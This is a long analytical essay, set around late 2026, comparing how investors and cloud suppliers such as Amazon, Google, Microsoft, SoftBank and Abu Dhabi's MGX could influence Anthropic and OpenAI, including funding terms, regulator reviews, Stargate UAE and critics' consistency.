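The strength of this incentive depends on the undisclosed numbers. Anthropic's revenue grew more than twelvefold in a year, so it may have easily passed targets set in April. The public offering also made the money less important, since it brought Anthropic $91.6 billion with no revenue condition. A milestone worth $30 billion would have been much harder to ignore in 2025, when the company had raised less than that in total.

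Amazon's conditions tie money to capacity, which encourages Anthropic to keep building on Amazon's machines even if another supplier has better ones. *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites an Amazon quarterly report from July 2026 showing that $15.0 billion of the promised $20 billion remained. Amazon's offer expires 30 months after a "liquidity event", which would be about May 2029 if the listing counts as one.

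### Following a dollar from Google

Google both invests in Anthropic and supplies it, so some of the $10 billion it invested in November 2026 returns to Google.

If Google invests a dollar in Anthropic for a small fraction of a share, and Anthropic uses that dollar to pay its Google cloud bill, Google records a dollar of revenue. Google has to spend part of that dollar on chips, buildings and electricity to supply the computing power. If that costs 60 cents (an invented figure), Google has in effect bought a dollar of Anthropic stock for 60 cents.

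Anthropic then uses the computing power to run Claude for a customer, who may be paying through Google's marketplace. Google keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic, which spends some of it on more computing. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure.

Google's investment does not appear to be the main source of the money Anthropic pays it for cloud services. If it were, those sales would be partly an illusion, and Anthropic could not keep buying if Google stopped investing. Google had invested about $33 billion by the listing, which is 27% of the minimum Anthropic must pay it by 2033. Amazon's $18 billion is 16% of its own contract. Even if Anthropic had saved every dollar from each investor to pay that investor's bill, most of the money would still have to come from elsewhere.

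The circle mattered more in the past. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, found that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. Customers' payments could have covered at most half of that, so the rest had to come from investors. A year later the cost was 55% of revenue, and customers' payments could cover all of it.

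Broadcom's financing is more clearly circular, because the supplier is financing its own sale. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic in place of rent on equipment it leases to the company, and Anthropic cannot receive cash for the notes. Anthropic must eventually repay the debt, which normally carries 9% interest that Broadcom adds to the balance each quarter. At that rate, a dollar of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 in five years.

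Anthropic's dependence on Google comes from how long it would take to find other machines and adapt Claude to them, not from how much of Google's investment returns to Google as cloud spending. If Anthropic paid its whole Google cloud bill with customers' money, none of the investment would return this way, but Claude would still run on Google's machines. A company that got all its funding from one investor and spent it on that investor's cloud could still leave easily if other clouds had spare capacity.

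### What regulators found

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024 to see whether they counted as mergers. In September it decided it could not review Amazon's because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and the two companies did not have a large enough combined share of a UK market. In November it closed the Google case after finding that Google had not acquired "material influence" over Anthropic. Material influence is the lowest level of control that UK merger law recognizes.

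Only the Google decision directly addressed influence, and it supports Anthropic's claim to independence. The Amazon decision depended on how small Anthropic was at the time. Both decisions came before the 2026 contracts, at a time when Anthropic had promised Amazon and Google far less money and sold far fewer of its models through their marketplaces.

The US FTC can demand documents from companies without accusing them of wrongdoing, and it used this power to study Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. In a report published on January 17, 2025, FTC staff found that the cloud companies had gained equity, some rights to share in revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to have some control or exclusivity (FTC, 2025). The partnerships also required the AI companies to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services.

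The staff worried that such deals could make it harder for other companies to get computing power and skilled engineers, make it costly for an AI company to change suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that others lacked. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. The report covered several partnerships together, so it is a poor guide to exactly which rights Amazon or Google had at Anthropic. But the staff's concerns about switching costs and information closely match the risks Anthropic described to investors the following year.

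The US Justice Department briefly went further. After winning its search monopoly case against Google, it proposed in November 2024 that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would hurt its ability to raise money. The department dropped the proposal in March 2025, citing the risk of unintended consequences, but did not conclude that the stakes were harmless. It asked instead that Google give notice of future AI investments.

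Lichtenberg reports that Khan, who had opened the FTC inquiry as the agency's chair, told Axios in the week of Anthropic's listing that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. Her remark deserves some weight because the overlap had grown so much since her inquiry. But it is not a new finding, and no regulator had tested the 2026 agreements as the UK authority had tested Google's earlier one.

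The lack of votes also affects what the public learns. A company selling shares must list its main shareholders and describe its dealings with "related persons", but the rules define both groups largely by voting stock. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Anthropic's largest relationships therefore fall outside the sections of the prospectus meant to show such ties. Readers can find the Google and Amazon contracts elsewhere in the document, but they have to work out the overall relationships themselves.

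### Anthropic's defense and its own warning

Anthropic's best answer to concerns about control is its voting structure. Amazon and Google cannot remove Dario Amodei, choose a director or force the company to release a model.

Their Class N shares carry votes only in the few cases where the law requires it. Delaware law generally gives a class of shareholders a separate vote on charter changes that would damage that class's rights. Amazon and Google would probably have most of the Class N votes in such a case, so they could protect their own financial terms, but this would not let them direct Anthropic's research.

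Besides Google and Amazon, Anthropic buys computing from Microsoft and SpaceX. Having several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to dictate terms, but Anthropic still relies on competitors. SpaceX, for example, also develops models that compete with Claude (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors," and that the resulting conflicts of interest were "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate."

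Lawyers write such warnings broadly, partly to protect companies from lawsuits, so this one should not count as an admission. It still limits the defense. Anthropic's voting rules are a good answer to the fear that its investors will take control of the company, but they do nothing about a supplier that delivers late, a marketplace that raises its fees or a competitor that can see Anthropic's prices, which are the risks Anthropic told investors it might be unable to prevent.

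### Whether the investors changed a safety decision

In the most relevant known episode, Amazon asked for more caution, the reverse of what critics usually fear. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Semafor reported that the White House was worried that users could get around the model's guardrails, and that Anthropic had brushed off the concern. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about an Anthropic model before the government acted, according to The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*.

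In *Then There Were Two*, a newsletter on the AI business, Parekh writes that Amazon warned the US government about the risks of Anthropic's models. He takes this as a sign that the partners compete more sharply than it appears.

Jassy may have given the warning out of rivalry, since Amazon sells its own models. But Amazon also earned fees from selling Claude and owned a stake that its managers could expect to be worth far more after a successful listing. A crackdown a few months before that listing threatened both. This makes it more plausible that Jassy was worried about the model itself, although he could have had several reasons. The order of events doesn't prove that his warning led to the controls.

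If it did, Amazon affected what Anthropic could sell without using any shareholder right. Officials in Washington will listen to a large cloud company, and Amazon's close work with Anthropic makes its warnings more credible. No rule about Class N shares could have stopped Jassy from speaking to officials, and most people who worry about AI risk would not want a rule that did.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is evidence of its independence from Amazon and Google. The company resisted the use of its AI for autonomous weapons, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation. Amazon and Google both sell cloud services to the US military, so they would probably have preferred a less confrontational partner. Anthropic continued the dispute while relying on both companies for funding and computing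 power.

There is no public evidence that either investor has persuaded Anthropic to release a model early, weaken a safeguard or abandon a safety policy. That is some reason to think neither has, since Anthropic's staff leaked Amodei's memo about the Gulf within days, and a blunt demand from Google to skip a safety test would be much bigger news.

It is much weaker evidence about the pressure from the cloud bills and any revenue targets, because that pressure exists even if no investor asks for anything.

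## How OpenAI's funding deals differ from Anthropic's

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later moved its commercial work into a for-profit company, where outside investors have put their money. Anthropic never had a nonprofit parent, so an investment that would be ordinary there could come at a charity's expense at OpenAI.

### Microsoft's stake and its license

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and joined at least three later rounds. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it valued Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion, or roughly 27% of the new company (OpenAI, 2025). The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* still gave 27% in April 2026, but the stake was probably smaller by then. OpenAI sold about 14% of the company in its March 2026 round, which would reduce a 27% stake to about 23%, plus whatever Microsoft bought in that round.

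Microsoft also has a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, which covers the models' weights under the October 2025 agreement. By contrast, The Information reported in early 2025 that neither Amazon nor Google had access to Claude's weights. The license matters for safety because Microsoft might still have a legal right to use a model that OpenAI had decided was too dangerous to sell. The agreement requires "appropriate safety guardrails" for the most advanced models but doesn't define those guardrails.

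Microsoft also receives part of OpenAI's revenue. Its share is 20%, according to a Bloomberg figure in Storyboard18's *Microsoft secures $135 billion stake in OpenAI*. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion in the autumn of 2026, so Microsoft's share could be worth up to $10 billion a year.

These payments, worth billions of dollars, were originally due to end when a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In April 2026 the companies agreed that the payments would run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, up to a total cap they didn't publish, according to OpenAI (2026). They also made Microsoft's license non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell all its products through other clouds.

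### SoftBank's condition

SoftBank, a Japanese technology investment group, attached the most controversial condition to its money. In March 2025 it agreed to arrange up to $40 billion for OpenAI, some of it from other investors. The first $10 billion was due in April. According to SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the second payment, in December, would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" in time. Otherwise it would be $10 billion, which would halve the maximum total to $20 billion.

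A company's economic waterfall determines who receives its profits, in what order and up to what limit. Before its restructuring, OpenAI's waterfall capped investors' returns and gave the nonprofit everything above the cap. Afterward, investors held shares with no such cap, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, also held shares.

To illustrate what the nonprofit gave up, suppose the old rules let investors take the first $1 trillion of profit and the new rules give the nonprofit a quarter of all profit. These numbers are invented.

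| Total profit | Nonprofit's part under the old rules | Nonprofit's part under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $250 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.25 trillion |

The nonprofit does better under the new rules if OpenAI is merely very successful, but much worse if AI makes OpenAI richer than any company in history, which is the case the old cap was meant for.

SoftBank's published condition concerned profits and did not mention who would control OpenAI. The for-profit company is now a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, and "remains technically under the control of a nonprofit" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). SoftBank therefore did not pay OpenAI to end nonprofit control. But investors had reason to want that control weaker, since a nonprofit board can put its mission ahead of their returns. SoftBank's deadline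 also gave OpenAI a strong incentive to settle the restructuring quickly.

Microsoft also gained from the restructuring. In the agreement announcing its support, it got longer rights to OpenAI's technology and a promise that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it claim OpenAI's computing business before other suppliers could.

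SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion on December 26, 2025. Other investors put in more than planned, bringing the total to $41 billion and leaving SoftBank with about 11% of OpenAI, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Two months later, SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in three installments, the last due in October 2026. That would raise its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%. This time, SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) mentions only "customary closing conditions".

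### Amazon's $50 billion

Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest $15 billion in OpenAI immediately and up to $35 billion later. GeekWire found in Amazon's filings that two events would oblige Amazon to pay the second amount: an OpenAI stock market listing and a milestone that the companies blacked out. Amazon could also choose to pay earlier.

Amazon paid OpenAI the full $50 billion within five months. 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, a Chinese report on Amazon's quarterly filing, lists payments of $15 billion, $13.7 billion and $21.3 billion, the last in July. 金融界's *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI，持股约5%，OpenAI估值8520亿美元* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report, says neither event had happened when Amazon finished paying. The secret milestone therefore had little effect on OpenAI. Amazon had instead waited for the April change to Microsoft's contract, which allowed Amazon's cloud division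 to sell OpenAI's models.

Amazon got about 5% of OpenAI for $50 billion, after paying about $18 billion for 14.6% of Anthropic. The Anthropic stake was cheaper mostly because Amazon invested there much earlier.

Amazon's investment in OpenAI also depended on a commercial partnership. If the two companies had ended their collaboration agreement, Amazon would no longer have owed the $35 billion. OpenAI promised to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years, on top of an earlier $38 billion contract, and to use 2 gigawatts of capacity built on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Circular financing, if it is a concern at Anthropic, is a larger one at OpenAI, because Amazon's investment equals 36% of those two contracts, compared with 16% for its investment in Anthropic.

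### Abu Dhabi's investments

Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, shortly after ChatGPT set off a global AI race, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). MGX invested in OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in October 2024, which valued the company at $157 billion (The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026)). Three months later it became a founding partner of Stargate, which planned to build $500 billion worth of AI data centers in the United States, mainly for OpenAI. MGX was to supply only part of that money.

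OpenAI named MGX as one of several co-leads of its $122 billion round in March 2026, but MGX supplied less than a tenth of the money. Amazon, SoftBank and Nvidia accounted for $110 billion, and MGX, Microsoft and about two dozen other investors shared the remaining $12 billion. MGX therefore can't have bought more than 1.4% of the company in that round.

OpenAI relied more heavily on Emirati money that autumn. In October it was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and a group of UAE funds led by MGX was discussing providing up to $10 billion of it, according to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI presented that valuation as fixed. Within three weeks it had cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion, with the UAE investors and the American firm Coatue leading the round (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and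 Coatue lead*).

By early November OpenAI had also reduced its fundraising target to $20 billion at most. 钛媒体's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元* reported that the UAE group would probably be the largest investor, with a commitment in the billions, while SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing investments of hundreds of millions. OpenAI received the first $11 billion on November 6, and up to $9 billion more could follow, according to Deutscher's (2026) *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

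OpenAI would find the UAE group hard to replace. If the group supplied $5 billion, it would account for a quarter of a $20 billion round, whereas MGX supplied at most about 3% of Anthropic's Series G. Anthropic can also now sell shares to the public, while OpenAI doesn't plan to list until 2027. OpenAI wasn't desperate for money, since it had raised $122 billion in the spring, but it had more reason than Anthropic to please Abu Dhabi.

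*OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported in the same week that OpenAI had also signed agreements with the Abu Dhabi government, state investment institutions and energy companies, including some on the use of AI in public services. The timing doesn't prove that the investment depended on the agreements, but an outsider would find it very hard to call MGX's stake in OpenAI purely financial.

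### The data center in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025, during Trump's visit to the Gulf, the American and Emirati governments unveiled a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such site outside the United States and says a group led by G42 is building it. OpenAI is backing the first part of the campus, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE that will cost about $30 billion.

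The campus was part of a larger agreement between governments. In return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States (The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026)). Amodei's defense of Gulf investment relied on keeping money and hardware separate, whereas this agreement exchanged investment for hardware.

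Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that in December 2026 G42's data center company finished the two buildings that will house the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, and is now preparing them for use. Nagraj (2026) reports the same milestone in *UAE–US AI Campus*. Those 200 megawatts are a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4% of the planned campus.

The rest of Stargate UAE may differ a lot from the original design. Iran attacked the UAE with missiles and drones in 2026, damaged two Amazon data centers there and named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the project will now probably be spread across the country, and that the authorities are considering air defenses and some underground sites. G42 says the work is going as planned.

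Concrete and interceptors would protect the chips from Iran but not from the UAE's own government, the danger Amodei described in his January 2026 essay. According to The Straits Times, officials are considering placing the facilities with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said Stargate UAE could connect every Emirati government agency to the world's most advanced models. The government could use the models as a customer, so it probably wouldn't need to seize the data center.

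There is still a serious case for the project. The UAE had the money to buy computing from somebody, and the agreement moved it away from China. The US government also wanted the project, so OpenAI was not evading American policy. American companies already ran data centers in the country, including the Amazon sites that were damaged. If Amazon served Claude from any of its sites there, Anthropic's model was also running in the UAE, although Anthropic had built nothing there.

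### Six questions for both companies

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who invested? | Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon, Nvidia, MGX | Amazon, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, MGX, QIA |
| How much? | SoftBank $64.6 billion if it paid every installment; Amazon $50 billion; Nvidia $30 billion; MGX undisclosed | Google about $33 billion; Amazon about $18 billion; MGX probably $7 billion at most; QIA undisclosed |
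| What votes or board rights? | The nonprofit has formal control; investors' individual rights are not public | Founders have 50.1% of general votes and the trust chooses most directors; Amazon and Google generally have no vote; MGX has roughly 1% |
| What computing contracts? | More than $665 billion in all; $250 billion promised to Microsoft in 2025 and $138 billion to Amazon | $895.4 billion in all; at least $121.3 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon |
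| What infrastructure on authoritarian soil? | Stargate UAE: 1 gigawatt planned, buildings for 200 megawatts finished | None of its own that is publicly known |
| What effect on governance? | SoftBank made $20 billion conditional on new profit rules; the nonprofit kept formal control | No known change that an investor required; founders gained extra votes before the listing |

The row on votes is the least certain because Anthropic had to publish its voting rules when it listed, while OpenAI filed its registration papers confidentially in June 2026. OpenAI's investors may have consent or information rights that outsiders will learn about only when it goes public.

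The companies are most alike in how much they have committed to spend on computing. OpenAI's commitments, which The Information reported in July, equal about 13 years of its revenue at the autumn rate, and Anthropic's also equal about 13 years of revenue. The match is partly coincidence, because the figures come from different dates and the companies count revenue differently. Still, both would struggle to pay if they stopped releasing better models, so the concern that such commitments make a safety pause less likely applies to both.

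OpenAI owes a larger share of its debts to its own shareholders than Anthropic does. If the $665 billion includes the full Microsoft and Amazon contracts, OpenAI owes 58% of it to those two investors. Anthropic owes about 26% of its debts to Amazon and Google.

MGX and Amazon own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. MGX and the Emirati state profit whichever company does better. Amazon sells both companies' models alongside its own, and each company has to assume that Amazon knows a good deal about the other.

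### Which differences justify a different judgment

The data center is the best reason to judge OpenAI more harshly, because it puts chips within the Emirati government's reach and MGX's investment in Anthropic does not. How dangerous that is depends on how much OpenAI and its partners build. At 200 megawatts, the site is useful to the UAE but small compared with what the industry plans. At 5 gigawatts, it would be one of the largest concentrations of computing power anywhere. Someone who thinks it more urgent to keep the Gulf away from China could reasonably judge the project favorably, but would still have a good reason to judge the two companies differently.

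SoftBank's condition justifies a smaller difference. SoftBank offered OpenAI $20 billion to change an arrangement that favored a charity, and OpenAI changed it. Anthropic's investors are not known to have demanded anything similar, but Anthropic had no cap on returns for them to remove, so it never faced the same choice. Google's revenue targets for Anthropic could also put more direct pressure on release decisions than SoftBank's condition did.

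Anthropic's terms leave it more independent of technology companies than OpenAI's do. Anthropic depends heavily on Amazon and Google for computing. OpenAI depends similarly on Microsoft, its largest corporate investor, but has also given Microsoft a license with lasting rights to its models.

Other differences shouldn't count for much. MGX invested in OpenAI more than a year before it joined an Anthropic round, so OpenAI did more to make Emirati money normal in the industry. But Abu Dhabi already owned Anthropic shares by then, through the FTX sale, and it earns a return from both companies. An objection to enriching the Emirati government, or to any partnership with it during the war in Sudan, applies to both. Amodei's regret doesn't help Anthropic much here, since it doesn't reduce the UAE's profit.

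The companies' earlier statements affect the charge of hypocrisy but not the charge of harm. Before Anthropic sought Gulf money, Amodei had warned about AI-powered authoritarianism, and the company had reportedly refused Saudi buyers. Altman had also argued in 2024 that democracies should lead in AI. In June 2026 he wrote that AI should not be in the hands of a few companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). That position fits poorly with a data center led by a company that the UAE's national security adviser controls. But OpenAI is not known to have reversed an earlier, principled refusal of Gulf money.

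It is therefore fair to ask Anthropic more questions about its consistency. OpenAI should still face questions about Stargate UAE, because having made fewer promises doesn't make the data center any safer.

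## Whether safety critics held both companies to one standard

Some people accuse safety critics of attacking OpenAI for taking money from Microsoft and Abu Dhabi but excusing Anthropic when it took money from Amazon, Google and Abu Dhabi. The critics' defenders reply that the deals were different and that the critics attacked Anthropic too.

The best evidence would come from people who wrote about similar deals at both companies. Two long essays on the Effective Altruism Forum come closest. The first, from around September 2025, covers the record of Anthropic's founders since their years at OpenAI. The second, from late 2025, covers Anthropic's governance and its leaders' promises. Both writers concluded that Anthropic no longer deserved the safety community's trust, and the first writer warned readers not to expect a balanced analysis.

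The essays are an unusual sample because people who trusted Anthropic had little reason to write thousands of words about its investors. The charge of a double standard is mostly about those people, so the essays can show that some critics held both companies to the same standard, but not that most did.

### Complaints about OpenAI's money

The harshest criticism concerned OpenAI's treatment of its nonprofit. *AI #134*, a September 2025 issue of Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, called it "one of the largest thefts in human history". The month before, critics had signed an open letter asking the company seven questions about its restructuring. Investors were partly responsible for what these critics objected to, since SoftBank had made $20 billion conditional on new profit rules. But "theft" described what the nonprofit stood to lose, and the word would have been just as fair or unfair if no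 investor had asked for the change.

The writer on governance raised investors' informal power at OpenAI only in a footnote. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days. The writer thinks investors' power beyond their formal agreements arguably helped to defeat the board, along with incentives inside the company. Microsoft had no vote on that board. If the writer is right, investors' informal power had a greater effect at OpenAI than critics have alleged it had at Anthropic.

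Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI drew a different complaint, that it sped up the race. The writer on the founders takes the story from journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. In 2019, Bill Gates was the only holdout among the Microsoft leaders considering the deal. He wanted a model that could digest books and answer questions about science. That April, OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged version of GPT-2, which impressed him just enough for the deal to go through. Microsoft invested $1 billion, and OpenAI spent most of it on discounted Microsoft computing, which it used to build GPT-3. The writer argues that if OpenAI had not scaled up its models so fast, it might have lost the investment and run short of computing power.

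Amodei was leading much of that scaling work, and Hao reports that he wanted GPT-3 to be as big as possible. The complaint about Microsoft's money is therefore partly a complaint about the people who later founded Anthropic.

The essays say much less about OpenAI's computing abroad or authoritarian influence at the company. MGX had owned OpenAI shares since October 2024, and Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) had reported the Stargate UAE announcement in May. Neither essay mentions the stake or the data center. Amodei objected to large training clusters in the Middle East in the July 2025 memo, but he was a competitor.

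Both essays discuss Anthropic's plan to take Gulf money, which it had mostly not yet carried out, but neither discusses the Gulf money OpenAI had already taken. This counts against the charge of favoritism.

### Microsoft's money and Amazon's

One essayist sees Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's in Anthropic as part of a pattern that began with DeepMind. Founders who worry about safety start a company, recruit engineers who share the worry and raise their first money from sympathetic backers. The company then comes to depend on a technology giant. DeepMind lost so much money that it had to sell to Google, OpenAI turned to Microsoft, and Anthropic took $8 billion from Amazon. Each time, the safety community lost faith in one company's leaders and backed the founders of the next. The essayist accuses Anthropic's leaders of making "shady deals like OpenAI leaders did".

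That is a single standard, although Anthropic fits the pattern least well because it gave up less to get the computing power it needed. Google bought DeepMind outright, and Microsoft got a long license to OpenAI's models. Amazon, whose machines Anthropic depends on, got a large non-voting stake and, as far as outsiders knew in 2025, no access to Claude's weights.

Critics had objected to Anthropic's fundraising long before the Gulf memo. In April 2023, TechCrunch published details of the company's pitch to Series C investors. Anthropic planned a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day and expected to spend a billion dollars on it over 18 months. The plan upset some people in the safety community, who had understood that Anthropic would compete on reliability and avoid pushing capabilities forward. The writer on the founders was also upset that the plan came out only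 through a leak. The objection resembles the one about the Gates demonstration. A company that needs a billion dollars has to impress investors, and an AI company usually does that with a more capable model.

In November 2024, Anthropic agreed with Amazon and the data analysis company Palantir to supply Claude to American defense and intelligence agencies. Later that month, Amazon announced a second $4 billion investment in Anthropic. The writer on the founders asks whether Amazon would have invested if Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude on Amazon's cloud. The question is reasonable, but Amazon had already invested $4 billion before the Palantir deal and had plenty of commercial reasons to invest more.

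The writer on governance makes the most specific allegation that an investor changed Anthropic's behavior. It concerns SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans. The bill would also have made cloud companies check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model. According to the essay, Anthropic lobbied very hard against this second provision, which hardly affected Anthropic but did affect Amazon. The writer concludes that this lobbying contradicted Amodei's later promise to "hold firm" against investors.

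If Amazon influenced the lobbying, it did so where outsiders seldom look, and no rule about voting shares would have prevented it. But the essay offers no direct evidence that Amazon asked for anything. Anthropic's public letter on the bill asked legislators to remove "duplicative or extraneous aspects", and one could fairly call identity checks for cloud customers extraneous in a bill about how developers test their models. Yet a company worried about malicious users getting dangerous models had no obvious reason of its own to oppose those checks.

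The same writer suspects that Amazon affected how Anthropic described its final position. Anthropic's letter to the governor was favorable on balance but did not formally support the bill. The writer thinks this let Anthropic tell Amazon that it had not supported the bill while telling its own staff and the safety community that it had. Many of the bill's supporters nevertheless welcomed the letter as one of the most important developments in the bill's favor.

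In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause" in training if one proved necessary. Later versions left the promise out, and the governance essay also complains that Anthropic never announced the change. Although Anthropic could still afford a short pause after the listing, keeping the promise would make it hard to justify compute commitments as large as those in its cloud contracts.

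OpenAI is not known to have made a comparable promise about its finances, so critics can accuse only Anthropic of not keeping its word here, though anyone who cares only about whether a company could afford to pause should worry about both.

Neither essay discusses Google as an investor in Anthropic, although Google had backed the company since 2023 and was selling a competing model. The omission matters because Google's stake and cloud contract came to rival Amazon's.

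Mowshowitz opened his October 2026 review of Anthropic's registration document with ten main takeaways, none of which named Amazon, Google or a Gulf fund. Four were about the company's finances and two about who governs it. One dealt with the convertible notes behind Anthropic's reported loss. Amazon held most of those notes, so he was discussing Amazon's investment, but he did not ask what influence came with it.

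The review leaves investors out of its top ten but has a separate section on who owns Anthropic. In the spring, *AI #165* had summed up Amazon's latest deal in its table of contents as "Anthropic adds 5GW from Amazon", as one would describe a business story. That is far milder than "one of the largest thefts in human history", but most of the difference is justified because Amazon had not taken anything from a charity.

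### Altman's chip plan and Amodei's memo

In 2024, Altman asked investors in the UAE to help pay for a vast expansion of chip manufacturing. A year later, Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. The writer who discussed the founders commented on both, but raised quite different objections to each.

Critics objected that Altman's plan contradicted his own argument for building AI quickly. He had written in 2023 that developing advanced AI sooner might be safer because there would be "less of a compute overhang". A compute overhang is a stock of chips much larger than AI developers are using. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and the largest model uses one. If someone discovers that bigger models work far better, developers could make them up to 100 times bigger almost overnight, and safety researchers would have no time to adapt.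 If the largest model already used 50 units, developers could only double it.

Under this argument, using up the spare chips early is safer. But if Altman then raised money to increase the supply to 1,000 units, developers could make the 50-unit model twenty times larger. The writer who discussed the founders thinks the original argument fails even without Emirati money, because using more chips raises demand and manufacturers respond by making more.

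Altman could fairly answer that only unused chips create an overhang, and he presumably wanted these chips so that OpenAI could use them as they were produced. That would resolve the contradiction but remove much of the safety benefit he had claimed, because if the supply of chips keeps growing and developers keep using all of them, AI progress gets faster as well as smoother.

This objection would have applied equally to a plan to build the same factories with Norwegian pension money instead of Emirati money.

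The nature of the Gulf governments did matter in criticism of Amodei's memo. The writer who discussed the founders quoted Amodei's warnings about authoritarian governments and complained that Anthropic said nothing about AI strengthening authoritarianism in the United States. The writer suggested that this was because warning about China carried no financial risk for Anthropic, while warning about surveillance at home might have upset Amazon and the American agencies that were becoming its customers.

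Events have since weakened this argument. Amodei's January 2026 essay included democracies among the actors most likely to seize power with AI, and Anthropic then fought the Pentagon over autonomous weapons. A company that kept quiet to please its customers in Washington would be unlikely to do either.

The governance essay uses the memo for a different argument. Its writer thinks Anthropic's formal rules offer little protection against investors' soft power, which could affect where the company puts data centers, how strongly it supports export controls and which governments it lets use its models. The writer cites the SB 1047 episode as evidence that Amazon had already influenced Anthropic this way.

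But even if Amazon did sway Anthropic's lobbying, a Gulf fund might not be able to. In 2024 Anthropic relied on Amazon for capital and computing power. MGX later supplied a few percent of one funding round at most, and no computing power. The comparison would hold if Anthropic came to need one Gulf fund as much as it needed Amazon.

Anthropic's candor also made it an easier target. In his memo, Amodei admitted that investors could gain soft power and predicted that people would call the company hypocritical. OpenAI announced MGX's investments in the usual way, so a critic writing about soft power could quote the head of Anthropic but would have had to infer what OpenAI's leaders thought. It would be unreasonable to hold this candor against Anthropic, since OpenAI also took Gulf money and is not known to have expressed regret, but admitting the problem did not reduce it.

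The founders essay appeared about six weeks after the memo leaked, and the governance essay a few months later. The founders essay came more than a year after Altman approached the UAE. The longer gap is not evidence that critics went easy on Altman, because the essay was about Anthropic's founders and mentioned him in passing.

### MGX in both companies

The third comparison ought to be the easiest, because the same fund bought shares in both companies. It turns out to be nearly empty.

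Anthropic named MGX as an investor in the second sentence of its Series G announcement in February 2026. Anyone who had objected to the July 2025 memo could now object to an actual deal, but the two writers who had discussed the memo at length had published their essays before the announcement.

The best-known attack on the deal came from the news site The Intercept, which quoted Matthew Tokson, a law professor and not a safety critic in the usual sense. Tokson attributed Anthropic's talk of national security partly to a wish for light regulation.

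Safety critics were still criticizing Anthropic in early 2026, but over issues other than its investors. A few weeks before Series G, *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, by Shakeel Hashim of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, criticized Amodei's positions on policy. Anthropic also revised its safety policy and dropped what many readers had taken for a commitment to pause development at certain levels of risk. During Anthropic's subsequent dispute with the Pentagon, Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast that many in the safety community follow, counted three charges against the company and its supporters: hypocrisy, naivety and a lack of respect for democracy. He thought the hypocrisy charge "completely wrong". The argument about Anthropic's consistency concerned what the company refused to sell to a democracy.

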